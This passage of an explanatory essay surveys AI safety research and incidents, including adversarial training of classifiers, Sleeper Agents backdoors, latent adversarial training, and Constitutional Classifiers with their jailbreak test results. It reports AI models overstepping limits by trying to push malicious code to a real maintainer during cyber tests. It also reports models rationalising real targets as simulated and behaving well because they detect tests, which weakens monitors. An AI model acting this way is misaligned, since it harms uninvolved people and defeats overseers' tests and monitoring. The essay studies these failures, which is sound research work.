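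The team gave the contractors the wrong incentive by asking them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. The contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had been hurt the day before, so the classifier never trained on the worst failures. The team also updated the classifier only a few times, which let contractors reuse the same trick many times. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would let it reject text that looked like an attack without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere.

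The team's test set was too small to demonstrate high reliability, even if the team had achieved it. On 100,033 snippets of ordinary text, the best of its four classifiers had two misses and the worst had three. To be 95% confident that a classifier misses fewer than one snippet in a million, people would have to check about three million snippets without finding a miss.

On AXRP, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He connected the two measurements with two strategies a deceptive model could use. If the model waits for a clear sign of deployment before misbehaving, the time needed to find a failure roughly measures how hard that sign is to construct. If it misbehaves at random, random sampling measures how often it does so. The project made measurable progress only against the first strategy, and only for attacks similar to those in training.

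The experiment doesn't show that adversarial training must fail, because the classifier was small (304 million parameters) and many of its mistakes were failures to understand the text. Redwood's researchers considered this a flaw in their choice of task, since a system that is trying its best can still miss an obscure injury. They thought later experiments should study catastrophes that require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information. A capable system should easily avoid those, since it only has to refrain from doing them. Christiano concentrated on malign failures for the same reason.

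### A trigger that training did not remove

A skilled system can also fail on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted such behaviour in language models to see whether standard safety training would remove it. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted weaknesses when the year was 2024. Another was helpful until a marker in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and then repeated a hostile phrase.

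The planted behaviour survived supervised learning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when later training had taught them to leave that reasoning out.

For adversarial training, another model wrote prompts intended to provoke the hostile phrase. It wasn't given the trigger, but some of its prompts worked anyway, and training penalised those responses. Afterwards the trained model almost never produced the phrase in response to such prompts, but it still produced the phrase almost every time the real trigger appeared. The training had taught it to distinguish the trigger from imitations, which made the behaviour harder to find without making it less likely in deployment.

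Christiano had illustrated this danger with the factors of RSA-2048, and the experiment produced it in a model people could test. It is also a more serious version of what Redwood suspected about its classifier. But Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained the behaviour into the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would create it.

A follow-up by Anthropic, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), found the planted behaviour much easier to detect from the model's internal activity. The researchers used a probe, a simple formula applied to that activity. They built it from a pair of contrasting statements about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that the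 signal might have resulted from how they had planted the behaviour. A model that developed a hidden aim by itself might not represent it so plainly.

### Attacking the model's internal state

If testers can't find the trigger, they can try to produce its effect inside the model. *Latent adversarial training* does this by changing the values the network passes from one layer to the next. It is a practical form of Christiano's suggestion that a tester could set the dispatcher's internal signal for "flood" without faking hours of camera footage.

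Divide a network into early layers f and later layers g, so that its output for input x is g(f(x)). Let y be the correct output, and let δ be a change to the internal values, no larger than some limit ε. Training then looks for network parameters that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

For each example, the tester first searches for the small internal change that does the most damage. Training then adjusts the network to give the right answer despite that change. The tester doesn't need to find an input that would cause the change.

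In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper and colleagues (2024) tested the method on image and text classifiers and on models that generate text. They reported that it usually gave better protection against new kinds of attack than ordinary adversarial training, and better performance on normal inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) made the attack more specific by searching for internal changes that pushed the model towards a particular harmful response. Training against these changes removed planted behaviours more effectively than training without the attack, even though the researchers did not use the trigger that sets those behaviours off.

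The method still depends on knowing roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, because the tester needs a target to push the model towards. It also depends on the limit ε. If ε is too small, the change may not reach the state that the real trigger would cause. If it is too large, the tester can create states that no input could produce, and training then wastes effort on false alarms or damages useful abilities. Success against a planted trigger also doesn't guarantee success against a capable model whose harmful plan draws on many parts of its network.

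### Filters in commercial use

Redwood's design, a separate classifier that screens a stronger model, has since become a practical safeguard against dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a version that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had language models generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. One classifier screens the request and another screens the answer as the model writes it.

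In an automated test of 10,000 attempts to get around the model's safeguards, the filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%. People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding any one technique that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. When Anthropic later opened a demonstration to the public, four participants got past all eight levels.

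*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes an updated system that first runs a check requiring little compute on all traffic, then sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that requires more. It also uses probes that read the model's internal activity. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and resisted attacks well over more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

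Contractors with the search tool needed only 26 minutes on average to defeat Redwood's filter, so this is a large advance in finding and fixing a classifier's failures. The task was easier because the forbidden subject is narrow and the developers could generate as many examples as they wanted. The filters can also be useful without being perfect because an attacker needs many detailed answers, whereas a catastrophe in Christiano's sense may take only a single action. The attackers here were also people working without the model's help. A malign model could have more information about the filter's weaknesses than the developers do, and it would have many opportunities to exploit them.

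### Failures too rare to sample

Developers would rely less on luck to find failures if they could calculate how often a model fails. Wu and Hilton (2024) of ARC compared ways of doing this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how likely small language models with one, two or four layers were to produce a particular word or word fragment on inputs drawn from a known distribution. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities.

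Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. An output with a probability of one in ten million would appear in fewer than 1% of random samples of that size, so random sampling would nearly always estimate its probability as zero. Wu and Hilton tried two alternatives.

The first, importance sampling, changes the inputs to make the output more likely and then corrects for the change, as in the estimates of the robot's falls. The second, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its internal values to values that the sample didn't contain. One version splits each set of internal values into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and forms every combination of them. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

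Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But ARC is more interested in the second approach, which works from the model's internal structure, because importance sampling has to find inputs that bring the behaviour closer to occurring. If the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, a tester can't find it by gradually changing an input. The second approach wouldn't need to find the trigger, in principle. In these experiments, though, it relied on the assumption that the two parts vary independently, which a hidden trigger could easily violate. ARC's later estimator for multilayer perceptrons doesn't settle this, because it covers only networks with random weights.

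In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a large model would give a specified harmful answer to each question in a test. These estimates are informative even if the harmful answer never appears, because a question with a probability of one in a million is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a trillion. They then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added questions.

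One forecasting rule assumes that −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n, where p is the highest probability of a harmful answer to any of n questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10^−9 and the riskiest of 10,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a third while the number of questions grew a hundredfold. Under the rule, it shrinks by a third again with each further hundredfold increase, so the riskiest of a million questions should have a probability of about 10^−4, and the riskiest of 100 million about 0.2%. The model would be likely to give the harmful answer if people asked that last question a few hundred times.

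The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested, across several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. A developer can use them to anticipate a problem before a billion users encounter it. But they assume that the questions users ask come from the same source as the test questions, and that the tail of the distribution keeps its shape. If a model misbehaves only when a trigger is present, test questions without the trigger show no trend to extrapolate.

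### A model that could say what was harmful

All these methods assume that the difficulty lies in finding or recognising the failure. An incident in July 2026 suggested a different difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures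 in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated. This may have been an honest mistake, and the model might have stopped if it had known the targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode offline. In long tasks, a model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person and unrelated to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the situation.

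With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But the clarifications didn't make it attack less often. With all 16, it continued in every run. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing an attack as continuing. When they added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

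The prohibition therefore had a large effect, while the facts had no measurable effect. This counts against the hope that a system which knows what is catastrophic will avoid it. Shah had suggested that even a fairly weak corrigible agent would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. Mythos 5 had the knowledge, in the sense that it gave the right answer when asked, but its actions didn't depend on that answer. The result doesn't refute Shah, who was talking about agents that are corrigible, but it does show that correct answers to questions about harm are poor evidence of corrigibility.

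Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three Anthropic models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated and that they considered plainly invalid. One treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that no human was involved, though many human programmers use such tools. Mythos 5 gave these invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All the errors supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on, which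 the researchers called a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspected that training had favoured models whose reasoning reached conclusions useful for finishing the task, but they didn't know enough about the training to check.

If the model can recognise harm when asked, developers could have a separate copy ask the question before each important action. This would work like the blocker in the Atari experiments, but with a far more capable judge. The replay suggests that developers should be careful about what the judge reads. The model's original summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, and the researchers had to replace these with neutral wording before they began. Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked on the task. A judge that relied on the acting model's account could inherit its mistake, and the same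 would apply to iterated amplification, where a person and several copies depend on one another's reports.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a similar weakness. Anthropic had investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models believed they were in a simulation but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's assessment that its monitor would probably have missed one of them because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 past transcripts found three of the incidents but overlooked the set that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

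### Behaving well because it is a test

The institute built 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks to find out whether the behaviour was limited to one episode. In each task, a model had already tried legitimate means several times and failed. The institute recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason each model gave when it did not.

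| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
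| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 0% result is more reassuring for Opus 5.5 than for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same disposition might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because the attack was off limits. But it completed only 300 runs, and a model that attacks in 1% of such situations would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without attacking.

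A larger doubt is whether the later Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 because they were better aligned or because they were better at detecting tests. Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models' output did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which one accounts for the improvement.

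Awareness of this kind weakens both steps of adversarial training, finding failures and training on them. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in a certain kind of real situation, but recognises 95% of the tests that imitate it and behaves well in those. The tests show a failure rate of only 0.5%, so the tester finds few examples to train on. If training on those few teaches the model to recognise the remaining tests, the measured rate falls to zero and the real rate stays at 10%. *Sleeper Agents* found the same pattern with a planted trigger. Here the difference between a test and the real world can serve as the trigger without anyone planting it.

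Schoen and colleagues (2025) saw part of this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert action. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested. The researchers varied the amount of this reasoning and found that awareness of being tested reduced covert action, while a lack of awareness increased it. Some of the improvement was therefore probably specific to tests.

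A model can also conclude that its surroundings are simulated, which pushes the results in the opposite direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily than it would have against a real target, so its 32% could be too high. But the incidents show that this belief offers little protection, since the models in those cases were wrong. OpenAI found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated.

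More realistic tests, which the institute is working on, would help with both problems. They would also bring developers closer to meeting the condition in Hubinger's calculation that a deceptive model can't tell training from deployment. But realism may not be enough. In an earlier study of whether models sabotage safety research, UK AISI pointed out that a sophisticated model might do so only when it was confident of success, and that the study's methods might not catch this. Such a model could believe a test was real and still behave well because the test never gave it a good enough opportunity for sabotage.
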